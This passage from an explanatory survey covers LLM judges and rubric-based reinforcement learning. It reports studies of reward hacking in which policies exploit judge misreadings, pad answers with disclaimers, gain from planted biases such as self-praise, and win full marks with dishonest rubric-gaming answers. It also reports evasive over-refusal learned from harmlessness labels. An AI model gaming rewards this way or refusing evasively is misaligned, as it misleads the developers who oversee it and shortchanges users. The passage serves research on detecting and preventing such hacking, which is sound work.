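An author can show the judge graded cases, or have a model write the rubric from them, instead of describing the boundary. Some tools, such as EvalGen, use an author's grades to choose between candidate checks. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) compared worked examples with a derived rubric in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, using a method they call RubricForge.

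Their main test used records of an AI agent handling simulated requests from airline and retail customers. A check of the final database showed whether the agent had done what the customer needed. RubricForge starts from a generic rubric and has the judge grade a small batch of records. A model then rewrites the rubric using the records the judge got wrong and their correct results. The program keeps a revision if it does at least as well as the best existing rubric on a separate validation set. The researchers used 85 records for the rewriting, 26 for validation and 62 for the final test.

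The final rubric had five criteria, including whether the agent had completed the request and whether its tools had returned errors. The next table shows how the judge did on the test records, of which 52 were failures and 10 were successes.

| Rubric | Failures passed | Successes failed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 9 of 52 | 8 of 10 | 72.6% |
| Generic, with four worked examples | 17 of 52 | 7 of 10 | 61.3% |
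| RubricForge | 6 of 52 | 8 of 10 | 77.4% |

Wrongly passed failures fell from 9 to 6, a drop of a third, though the paper describes it as roughly half. The difference in overall accuracy between those two rubrics was not statistically significant. A judge that failed every record would have been right 83.9% of the time. On a second benchmark, about online shopping, the derived rubric reduced wrongly passed failures only from 23 to 22 of 47.

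In one of the three failures that the judge caught only with the derived rubric, the booking tool returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. With the generic rubric, the judge passed this record, perhaps because the agent's closing message sounded confident. With the derived rubric, the judge failed it, but mainly cited the criterion on authentication, which has little to do with a payment error. An operator should therefore read the judge's reasons as well as count its verdicts.

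The four worked examples seem to have made the judge more generous without making it better at recognizing success. Clinician-graded examples made the medical judges stricter but little better at telling the responses apart. Neither result shows that worked examples can't help, since four may be too few and the judge in RubricForge was a small 7-billion-parameter model. But an operator who adds examples should check whether the judge has become better at separating good replies from bad ones or just passes more or fewer of both.

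A derived rubric also depends on what the labels record. A database can show that a booking failed, but not that an agent was rude. At the support desk, labels based on whether customers managed to sign in would produce criteria about completing the task but none about unnecessary words.

### Locking the specification

A judge that rereads a vague rubric for every reply may interpret it slightly differently each time. RULERS, described by Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, has a model turn the rubric into a checklist once and then reuses that checklist unchanged. The judge marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and has to cite evidence from the text. Where possible, a program checks that the cited evidence is really there. The items belonging to one quality, such as organization, give a score of

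μ = (sum of the marks) / (2 × number of items)

so marks of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 give 6/10 = 0.6. A final step uses 200 texts with human scores to convert the results to the scale that people used.

Hong and colleagues tried this with four judge models on four datasets, and RULERS agreed with human scores better than the other methods did in 14 of the 16 combinations. The other methods had no final conversion step, so the researchers also added one to them for GPT-4o-mini. The table shows that judge's agreement with human scores, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and large misses count more than small ones. "Direct" means the judge read the rubric and gave one score.

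| Texts | Direct | Direct, converted | RULERS | RULERS without locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| English learners' essays | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Descriptions generated from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Converting the scores accounts for part of the improvement over direct scoring, but a large gap remains on both sets of essays. Locking alone adds between 0.02 and 0.07. Each difference is small enough to be sampling error, although all are positive.

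The researchers also reversed the order of the criteria and, separately, paraphrased the rubric. Agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable for RULERS and changed more for methods that worked directly from the rubric. This difference between methods was smaller on the descriptions generated from data, whose rubric was short and simple. The test compared only overall agreement, which can stay stable even when individual scores change.

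Locking an interpretation doesn't make it correct. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that if the original rubric is vague or incomplete, the checklist may be too. If the model that writes the checklist takes "concise" to mean "short", the judge will apply a word limit to every reply. But the criterion's author can read the checklist before anyone uses it, which is much easier than inferring an interpretation from hundreds of verdicts.

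Requiring the judge to quote evidence works best for things that a text contains, such as a greeting, because the judge can't quote a step that isn't there. To catch a missing step, the support desk would need an item such as "tells the customer to sign out on the old phone", which the judge marks 0 if it finds nothing to quote. That item only makes sense for one kind of question, so the operator would have to list the necessary steps for each kind.

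### When new wording doesn't help

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) rewrote a rubric over several rounds without making progress. The judge rated code quality in 54 directories from 1 to 5, and Wahi compared its ratings with reference scores after each change.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
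| 3 | A cap on scores for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Steps for checking the verdict | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | A cap for a similar fault in user interfaces | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

In the last round, Wahi kept the rubric's wording but had the judge write its reasons before its score. A model generates text in order, so a score written first can't depend on reasons written later. Wahi argues that the output order will affect the judge even if it ignores the rubric's wording.

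The evidence for this is weak. On 54 directories, the final round produced only three more exact matches than the original rubric and five more than the round before. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the directories. The other 39 reference scores came from a model that Wahi had tuned to match the engineers, so a rubric change could have brought the judge closer to the engineers' standard without showing up in most of the results. But in Yorke's experiment, too, dropping the judge's reasoning and a few related instructions changed more verdicts than new criteria did. Putting the reasons first is also easy to test.

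Wahi's judge gave exact matches on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning, but with the same prompt it matched only 51.9% of the full set. If the full set included those 15, the judge matched about 16 of the other 39, or 41%. The prompt may have fitted the tuning cases too closely, or the judge may have agreed less with the model's scores than with the engineers'. The drop is a good reason to test a revised criterion on replies that weren't used to tune it.

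These studies show that new wording can greatly change how uniformly models interpret a rule. There is much less evidence that rewording brings their verdicts closer to what an author wants. He and colleagues didn't measure that, RubricForge's gain in accuracy could be due to chance, and RULERS changed several things besides the wording. If a clearer criterion leaves the operator's error counts unchanged, the judge may be unable to detect the fault, and more rewriting is unlikely to help.

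### What a precise criterion leaves out

Legislators face a similar choice between precise rules, which people can apply consistently, and broad standards, which can cover situations nobody anticipated. He et al. point out that a broad standard is safer when institutions such as appeal courts can correct bad interpretations. A language-model judge scoring thousands of replies usually has no such institution to correct it, which favours precise criteria.

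But precise criteria fail on cases their author didn't foresee. Suppose the operator replaces "contains everything the customer needs" with a checklist requiring the reply to mention signing out, installing the app and signing in. Then a new version of the app starts deleting saved messages when someone signs out. A reply that doesn't warn the customer about this passes every item, and every judge will agree that it passes. The broader criterion would have allowed a judge to object, although the medical judges often missed such omissions.

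If u is the share of replies that raise something the author didn't foresee, a criterion's overall error rate is

error = (1 − u) × (error on foreseen cases) + u × (error on unforeseen cases)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that under the broad criterion the judge makes mistakes on 8% of both foreseen and unforeseen cases. Under the checklist, it makes mistakes on 1% of foreseen cases and 50% of unforeseen ones. If 5% of replies are unforeseen cases, the checklist's error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 3.5%. If 20% are, it is 10.8%. The checklist is better as long as fewer than about one reply in seven is an unforeseen case. The share of unforeseen cases can grow as products change, or when developers train a model on the verdicts and it learns to exploit what the checklist omits.

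Adding a rule for each new failure can change how the judge applies the existing rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared verdicts on each of 57 rules when the judge saw the rule alone and when it saw the full set. Depending on the model, verdicts changed by a statistically significant amount on 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, and judges were generally more lenient with the full set. "Be concise and conversational" was among the rules with large changes. Some of this leniency may be legitimate, since a rule about completeness can justify a longer reply. But judges were also more lenient on rules meant to be absolute, such as one on preventing imminent harm. He and colleagues tested their revised rules one at a time, so the improvement they found may not carry over to a full constitution.

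The support desk could keep both kinds of criterion and have the judge apply them in separate calls. The checklist would cover failures the operator has already seen, and the broad criterion, with its purpose stated, would cover the rest. This requires at least one extra call per reply. When a reply passes the checklist but fails the broad criterion, the operator should read it, because either the judge has misread the broad criterion or the checklist is missing an item.

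## Training a model on the judge's verdicts

When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, the model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, so a small gap between what a criterion's author means and how the judge reads it can become a large one. Anthropic encountered this problem in 2022, in one of the first projects to train a model on written principles.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless chat assistant without paying people to label harmful responses. They wrote 16 principles, one of which asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". For each pair of responses, a language model used one randomly drawn principle to choose between them. Bai and colleagues trained a second model to predict these choices, along with people's choices about helpfulness, and then trained the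 assistant to score well with that model.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as clearly more harmless than earlier versions. But with too much training, it became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions and added stock reassurance to most of its answers to them. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, it said no, explained why, and then added "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues called this Goodharting. A friendly person might well say this, so a judge's preference for it may be defensible in any one pair, but presumably nobody wrote the principles to get it in every answer.

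The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or over-reactive responses. They report that behaviour seemed to improve but give no measurement. Using all 16 principles also worked better than using one, and training on how strongly the judge preferred a response worked better than training on its choice alone. When the judge reasoned before choosing, it became nearly certain every time, and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the judge's stated confidence to between 40% and 60% reduced this.

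Human readers had caused a similar problem. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers picked the more harmless of two responses, and models trained on their choices became evasive, probably because refusing to discuss a subject is harmless. For the 2022 comparisons, Bai and colleagues told the workers to prefer a response that explained its objection over one that avoided the question.

### From verdicts to a reward

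Many newer systems train a model directly on rubric scores, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained, called the policy, usually doesn't see the rubric and learns about it only through the scores.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a weighted sum that also allows negative weights, for things a response should avoid:

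R = (weights of the positive criteria that hold + sizes of the negative weights whose criteria do not hold) / (sum of the sizes of all the weights)

The result lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the support desk gives 5 points for telling the customer to sign out on the old phone, 3 for the remaining steps and −2 for padding. The model being trained writes four replies to the same question.

| Reply | Sign-out step (5) | Other steps (3) | Padding (−2) | Reward |
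|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | (5 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 1.0 |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | (5 + 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.8 |
| C | No | Yes | No | (0 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5 |
| D | No | Yes | No | (0 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5 |

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each reply with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

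Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Here the average is 0.7, and the advantages are about 1.4, 0.5, −0.9 and −0.9, so the policy learns to include the sign-out step.

Suppose reply C mentions "leaving the old phone behind" and the judge wrongly counts that as the sign-out step. C's reward rises to 1.0, which changes the advantages of all four replies, to 0.9, −0.1, 0.9 and −1.6. The policy now learns to write replies like C as readily as replies like A. It also learns to avoid replies like B, which is wordy but would have got the customer signed in.

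### Weak and strong training judges

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how far a policy learns to exploit such mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Only the prompts and the judge differed between the four runs. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the policy's responses but played no part in the training.

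Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. In science, it wrongly passed 19.8% of criteria and wrongly failed only 4.4%. A policy trained on its verdicts can learn to produce answers that it wrongly passes.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit:

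exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Subject | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Larger policies had the same problem. Those with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 percentage points.

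The 65% rate applies only to new credits, not to everything the judge passed. A judge whose verdicts on borderline criteria vary will newly credit some of them at each check, even if the policy has learned nothing. The rise in the rate under the weak judge is therefore better evidence of exploitation than its level at any one point.

Training with the weak judge still improved the medical policy. On HealthBench, which another model graded, the policy started at 0.214, peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell back to 0.277 by step 450. The paper's text describes this as losing a quarter of the gain, though its figures imply about a fifth. Stopping at step 200 would have kept the full gain. With the strong judge, the policy peaked at 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

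The panel consists of models. An automated process generated the rubrics, so there was no human author whose verdicts the researchers could collect. They checked the panel against medical and science experts, but on other responses. The panel members' macro-F1 scores ranged from 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100, while the weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5. The strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel. The expert labels therefore give little reason to side with the panel when it disagrees with the strong judge, and some of the 15% to 21% may be the panel's mistakes.

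*Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that changing the judge can change the trained model even when the rubric stays the same. The paper uses several judges as the training reward and makes their disagreement part of the signal. This should help when the judges make different mistakes, but the judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study mostly made the same ones.

### Three recurring misreadings

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. One model described why the training judge was wrong in each case, and another sorted the descriptions into three groups. The descriptions leave out the medical or scientific content, so the last column gives invented support-desk equivalents.

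| Misreading | Share | What the judge did in one case | At the support desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Accepted several examples when the criterion required at least three, each explained | The criterion requires signing out and then signing in, and the reply mentions only signing in |
| Counting implied content as stated | 34.6% | Credited a statement it could infer when the criterion required an exact description | The criterion requires telling the customer to sign out, and the reply says "once you've finished with the old phone" |
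| Accepting a loose topical match | 29.4% | Matched the topic without checking for the specific claim | The criterion requires a warning that signing out deletes messages, and the reply says that the app stores messages |

Compound criteria give the least reason to hope that instructions can fix the judge, because the grading prompt already told it to fail a criterion if any part was missing. Splitting a compound criterion into separate items would probably work better, since a judge can't as easily accept half of a single requirement such as "tells the customer to sign out on the old phone".

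The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but both judges' errors fell into three categories in nearly the same proportions, and those proportions hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have triggered the same misreadings more often without triggering new kinds. However, the categories are broad and might hide some changes, and models did all the sorting.

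An author can look for these misreadings before training by writing replies that satisfy half of a criterion, hint at it or merely mention its subject. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which hacking patterns published by other researchers a policy exploits when it trains against a given judge. Developers could use such results to screen a judge before a long training run.

### When a better judge isn't enough

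A policy can also get worse by satisfying criteria that the judge reads correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the one they had trained using the strong judge, on 500 prompts. The three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

The judges without rubrics also scored both models from 1 to 7.

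| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's responses had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. They contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

The rubrics help to explain why. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% was on avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor, which are easy to add to any answer,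 like the reassurance in Anthropic's 2022 assistant.

Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways an answer can be bloated or misleading. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the two models on HealthBench, where about 22% of the weight is on avoiding faults, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. That fits the explanation, but HealthBench also differs from the training rubrics in other ways. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation directly by retraining the policy on a more balanced rubric.

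The judges "without the rubrics" still had instructions. Their prompt listed five qualities, including conciseness, and instructed them to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The trained model therefore did better under one reasonable set of instructions, and the original did better under another. The second set looks closer to what most patients would want, but no patients or doctors took part in the comparison.

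Judge quality still mattered. In a similar comparison with a single judge, the medical policy trained on the weak judge's verdicts lost 2.26 points overall, and the one trained on the strong judge's verdicts lost 0.95. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31. Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per setting, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

### Planting a bias and watching it spread

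In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which of the judge's habits the policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made both visible by adding a known bias to the reward:

training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 if not. They tried four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a specific layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each one on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, making eight runs. Hacking began when two things had happened together. The training reward had to pull away from the ordinary judge's score, and the feature had to become common among high-scoring responses.

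The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, at very different times.

| Dataset and feature | Association with success early on | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions, layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

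The middle column is an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It divides the odds of seeing the feature in a successful response by the odds of seeing it in an unsuccessful one. A value of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a value below 1 means it was more common in failures. Features that were more common in failures took much longer to spread, probably because training kept discouraging the responses that contained them.

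If the same holds for reading gaps, the support desk's policy could learn early to leave out steps. The operator does want shorter replies, and replies that leave out a step are usually shorter. The policy would be rewarded for many good short replies while it was starting to produce the bad ones.

How quickly a shortcut spread after that depended partly on how easily the model could produce it. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the words, blessings and self-praise at least 95% of the time but the layout only 66% of the time. The layout was also the only shortcut that spread slowly. A more capable policy might not have trouble producing the layout.

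Hacking clearly hurt performance on the task itself. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Training without a planted bias raised its score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. But the damage may not show up on a general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, which a language model also judges, the policy that had learned self-praise from the instruction-following dataset scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge also gave higher scores to self-praise.

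They then built an agent to find when hacking began from the training logs. It was given the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but was not told about the planted bias. The agent compared early and late responses, guessed at a shortcut, counted how often it occurred and narrowed down when the hacking started. The best version's estimates were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, 82 of them in the layout run. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 198 to 420 steps, depending on the model behind it. Monitors that looked at each step separately missed the hacking altogether in three of the six runs, which makes sense because a single response that ends with a blessing doesn't look suspicious.

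All six test runs contained hacking, so they can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had one planted bias, and the design treats the judge's error as an addition to an otherwise sound score. A misreading of "concise" is harder to separate from the quality the criterion's author wants. The "ordinary" judge in these experiments is also a language model, so it may misread criteria too. Wang and colleagues' agent detects hacking but doesn't correct the reward.

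### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make shortcuts less reliable by removing a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, always keeping at least three. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric so that their scores can be compared. If a policy has learned to open every answer with a summary because one criterion rewards good organization, the habit earns nothing extra on steps where that criterion is missing.

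In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini was the judge for training Qwen3 models of three sizes. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded responses to prompts from benchmarks not used in training. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

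| Largest model | Medicine, best score | Medicine, average late in training | Science, best score | Science, average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the late decline and had little effect on the best score. In science, it raised the late average by up to 7 points. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses did even worse.

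Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each is independently dropped half the time, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together, which raised scores late in training by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Most of these results come from a single run per setting, and the one repeated setting gives reason for caution. For the middle-sized model in medicine, the late average was 23.2% without dropout and 26.2% with half the criteria dropped. A second run of the same dropout setting scored 23.1%, so the gain disappeared. The 2.8-point benefit of grouping was also measured on that model, and it becomes a 1.1-point loss if the earlier pair of runs is compared instead. The science gains for the largest model are more convincing because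 they are much bigger than this variation between runs.

Dropout also left most of the problem in place. In medicine, the training judge passed and the second judge rejected about 37% of all criteria with dropout, compared with 40% without it. In science, even the better dropout run fell 16 points from its peak. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed. One who could use the second judge to find the peak would have done much better to stop there without dropout (67.5%) than to keep training with it (57.4%).

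The method is also unlikely to fix a misreading that affects every criterion. If a judge always counts hints as statements, it will do so on whichever criteria remain. The method also needs long rubrics, so the support desk couldn't use it with only three criteria. The medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria each.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Writing a separate rubric for each of thousands of prompts is expensive, so developers often have a model do it. The model then makes decisions that the criterion's author would otherwise make. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write rubrics for 169 questions that can't be answered from the supplied evidence.

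One question required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection and gave no such probability. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that awarded full marks for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. A second model, told to maximize its score, answered 0.0% and got 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no probability got 36.

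Qin and colleagues count a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scores at least as well as the honest one. On 150 of the questions, the share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8% for those written by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. On the 45 hardest questions, the range was 36% to 98%. When three of the rubric-writing models were asked to make sure that their rubrics rewarded faithful use of evidence, 22% to 49% of the rubrics for the hard questions were still exploited.

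All 45 attempts to exploit rubrics based on a prepared statement of what the evidence did and didn't support failed. The judge was the same small model throughout, so it could apply the right standard when the rubric contained one. In these cases, the criteria seem to be more at fault than the judge's reading of them. But someone first had to work out what the evidence supported for each question, and developers had hoped to avoid that work by generating rubrics.

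The exact rates are uncertain because another model decided which answers were dishonest. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model, using one fixed set of answers and scores, the exploitation rate went from 33% to 76%. They also did not train a policy. Their attacker could read the rubric, whereas a policy in training has to find the rubric's weaknesses by trial and error, though it has many thousands of attempts.

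*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of attack to repair rubrics. An attacker writes a bad response that satisfies every criterion, and a separate judge confirms that the fault is real and serious. A repair step then revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision if the bad response no longer gets full marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process can run for up to seven rounds.

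In the simplest example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says that it is in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the response gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location. In another example, a criterion asks for a definition of convergence without saying what the definition is, so a wrong definition passes. The repaired criterion states the correct definition.

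On nine sets of response pairs with known preferences, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of criteria hardly grew. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker was asked to describe possible weaknesses instead of writing an actual bad response. An author who reviews a rubric by hand could likewise try to write the worst reply that would still pass.

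Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three small models on the repaired rubrics and got the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. They call this only indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. The gains remained after adjusting for length and formatting, but they did not track whether the training judge's scores diverged from an independent judge's over time. They also used the same model as the attacker, the judge of faults and the repairer, so if it reads "concise" as "short", it won't recognize a truncated reply as an attack.

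### What to monitor and when to stop

A developer can't use the training reward to decide when to stop training. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the reward was highest at or near the end, even where the panel's score had peaked much earlier. The developer needs at least one measure that doesn't influence training, taken on a fixed set of held-out prompts.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
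|---|---|---|
| A stronger judge from another developer, using the same rubric | The training judge's misreadings | Misreadings that both judges share, and anything the rubric omits |
| Comparison with the original model, without the rubric | Bloat, errors and other faults that the rubric doesn't penalize | Faults that judges tend to overlook |
| Length, and how often phrases or layouts recur | Stock reassurance, disclaimers and templates | Shortcuts that leave no simple trace in the text |
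| The author's own verdicts | Any difference from what the author wants | Rare failures, because samples are small |

A stronger judge costs more per verdict, but it needs to grade only a sample. In the dropout experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost 20 times as much per word as the training judge, so Yang and colleagues used it every 20 steps instead of for every response.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a measure that needs no second judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how likely it is to write those same responses with and without the rubric. The difference, which they call the "self-internalization gap", shrinks as the policy absorbs the criteria. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so it gave a usable signal for stopping. But it measures progress towards responses that satisfy the rubric, so it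 can't show a developer that the rubric itself rewards the wrong thing. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking to the end of training, although the judges without rubrics preferred the original model.

The support-desk operator might see figures like these invented ones, with the operator grading 100 replies at each check without seeing the judges' verdicts.

| Training step | Training judge passes | Second judge passes | Operator passes | Average words |
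|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 58% | 57% | 70 |
| 100 | 75% | 71% | 70% | 55 |
| 200 | 86% | 76% | 66% | 41 |
| 300 | 93% | 74% | 52% | 30 |

If the operator relied on the second judge, they would keep the version from step 200. The operator's own verdicts suggest that the replies were already getting worse by then, probably because both judges read "concise" as "short". With 100 replies, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the fall from 70% to 66% could be chance, but the fall to 52% is much less likely to be. The sensible choice is to stop training, return to step 100 and read the replies that the judges have started to pass since then.

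The developer can save the policy at every check, stop once the independent measures have failed to improve for several checks in a row, and keep the saved version that did best on them. Waiting for several checks guards against stopping because of one noisy result. The harm from training too long varies a great deal. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with the weak judge, training to the end lowered the panel's score by less than 2 percentage points, while the science policy in the dropout experiments lost about 21. Choosing the best of many saved versions also favours any that happened to suit the second judge, so the author should keep some prompts back for a final check.

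The fix to make before training again depends on which verdicts diverged. If the second judge rejects replies that the training judge passes under the same rubric, the operator can split the criterion or use a better training judge. If both judges pass replies that the operator rejects, a stronger judge may not help, and the operator should look for a missing criterion or a word that both judges misread. Training can also produce new kinds of reply that cause criteria drift, so the operator should recheck earlier verdicts before using them as the standard for the next run.

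## Arguments over whether natural-language criteria remove Goodhart effects

Policies trained on a judge's verdicts have repeatedly learned to score well without getting better. Some people expect this problem to disappear once judges read criteria as their authors mean them. Others expect it to take new forms, because a criterion in ordinary words is still a proxy for what its author wants, and a policy can learn to exploit the way a judge reads it. A middle view is that better reading removes some Goodhart effects, weakens others and leaves the rest unchanged.

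### The case for removal

A fixed metric measures a few features and ignores the rest. If the support desk rewarded replies only for having fewer words, an empty reply would score highest. If the operator then required the word "install", the highest-scoring reply would be that word alone. Each added requirement closes one gap, but the list of things a customer might need has no obvious end.

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device that grants wishes literally. Someone's mother is trapped in a burning building, and they wish for her to be further from its centre. The device can grant this by hurling her out. The person also wanted her alive and unhurt, but the wish mentioned only distance. A language-model judge asked whether the mother had been rescued would reject that outcome, because it has learned what people mean by "rescued".

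A capable judge may also recognise gaming. It can distinguish a concise reply from a truncated one, which a word counter can't, and it can mark a reply down for looking as if it was written to win points. A Goodhart effect requires some difference between the measure and the goal, and that difference would be much smaller if the judge always read a criterion as its author does.

The idea is older than language models. Yudkowsky recounts in *Magical Categories* that Hibbard proposed an AI that would recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that it would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that the AI would recognise happiness more accurately than a human, so smiley faces could not fool it. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, but current models can easily tell a picture of a smile from a happy person, which supports Hibbard on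 the narrow question of recognition.

The best-known recent version of the argument is Barnett (2023), *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long argued that AI would be hard to align with human values. Barnett claimed that GPT-4 had made one part of the problem, value identification, look easier than they had suggested. Value identification means telling good outcomes from bad ones accurately enough that a system could safely optimise for the outcomes judged good. As evidence, Barnett cited GPT-4's reasonable answers to ethical questions and its tendency to do what people intended, even when their literal words allowed something else. Barnett concluded that developers could ask a later model whether an outcome was good, and rely on its answer about as much as on an ordinary person's judgement.

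Barnett stressed that the model's answers about human values are available to developers. A model that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, but developers can use a function that reports them in training. Such a function is close to a training judge with a very broad criterion.

Barnett's claim is narrower than the claim that natural-language criteria remove Goodhart effects. The essay sets aside the problem of making an AI care about the values it can identify. In the discussion that followed, Barnett also accepted that a human-level specification might cause "weird bugs" if a system optimised it to the extreme.

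### Replies from Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger

The three MIRI researchers whose views Barnett discussed all replied in the comments. Part of the exchange is about what MIRI had said years earlier, which matters little for language-model judges.

Yudkowsky said he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of, at least not "since 1996". In his view, the hard part is getting something into an AI's preferences, and getting it into the AI's predictions does not achieve that. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. Barnett replied that the essay's claim was about obtaining an explicit function that developers could use, and that it had never accused MIRI of expecting AI to misunderstand people.

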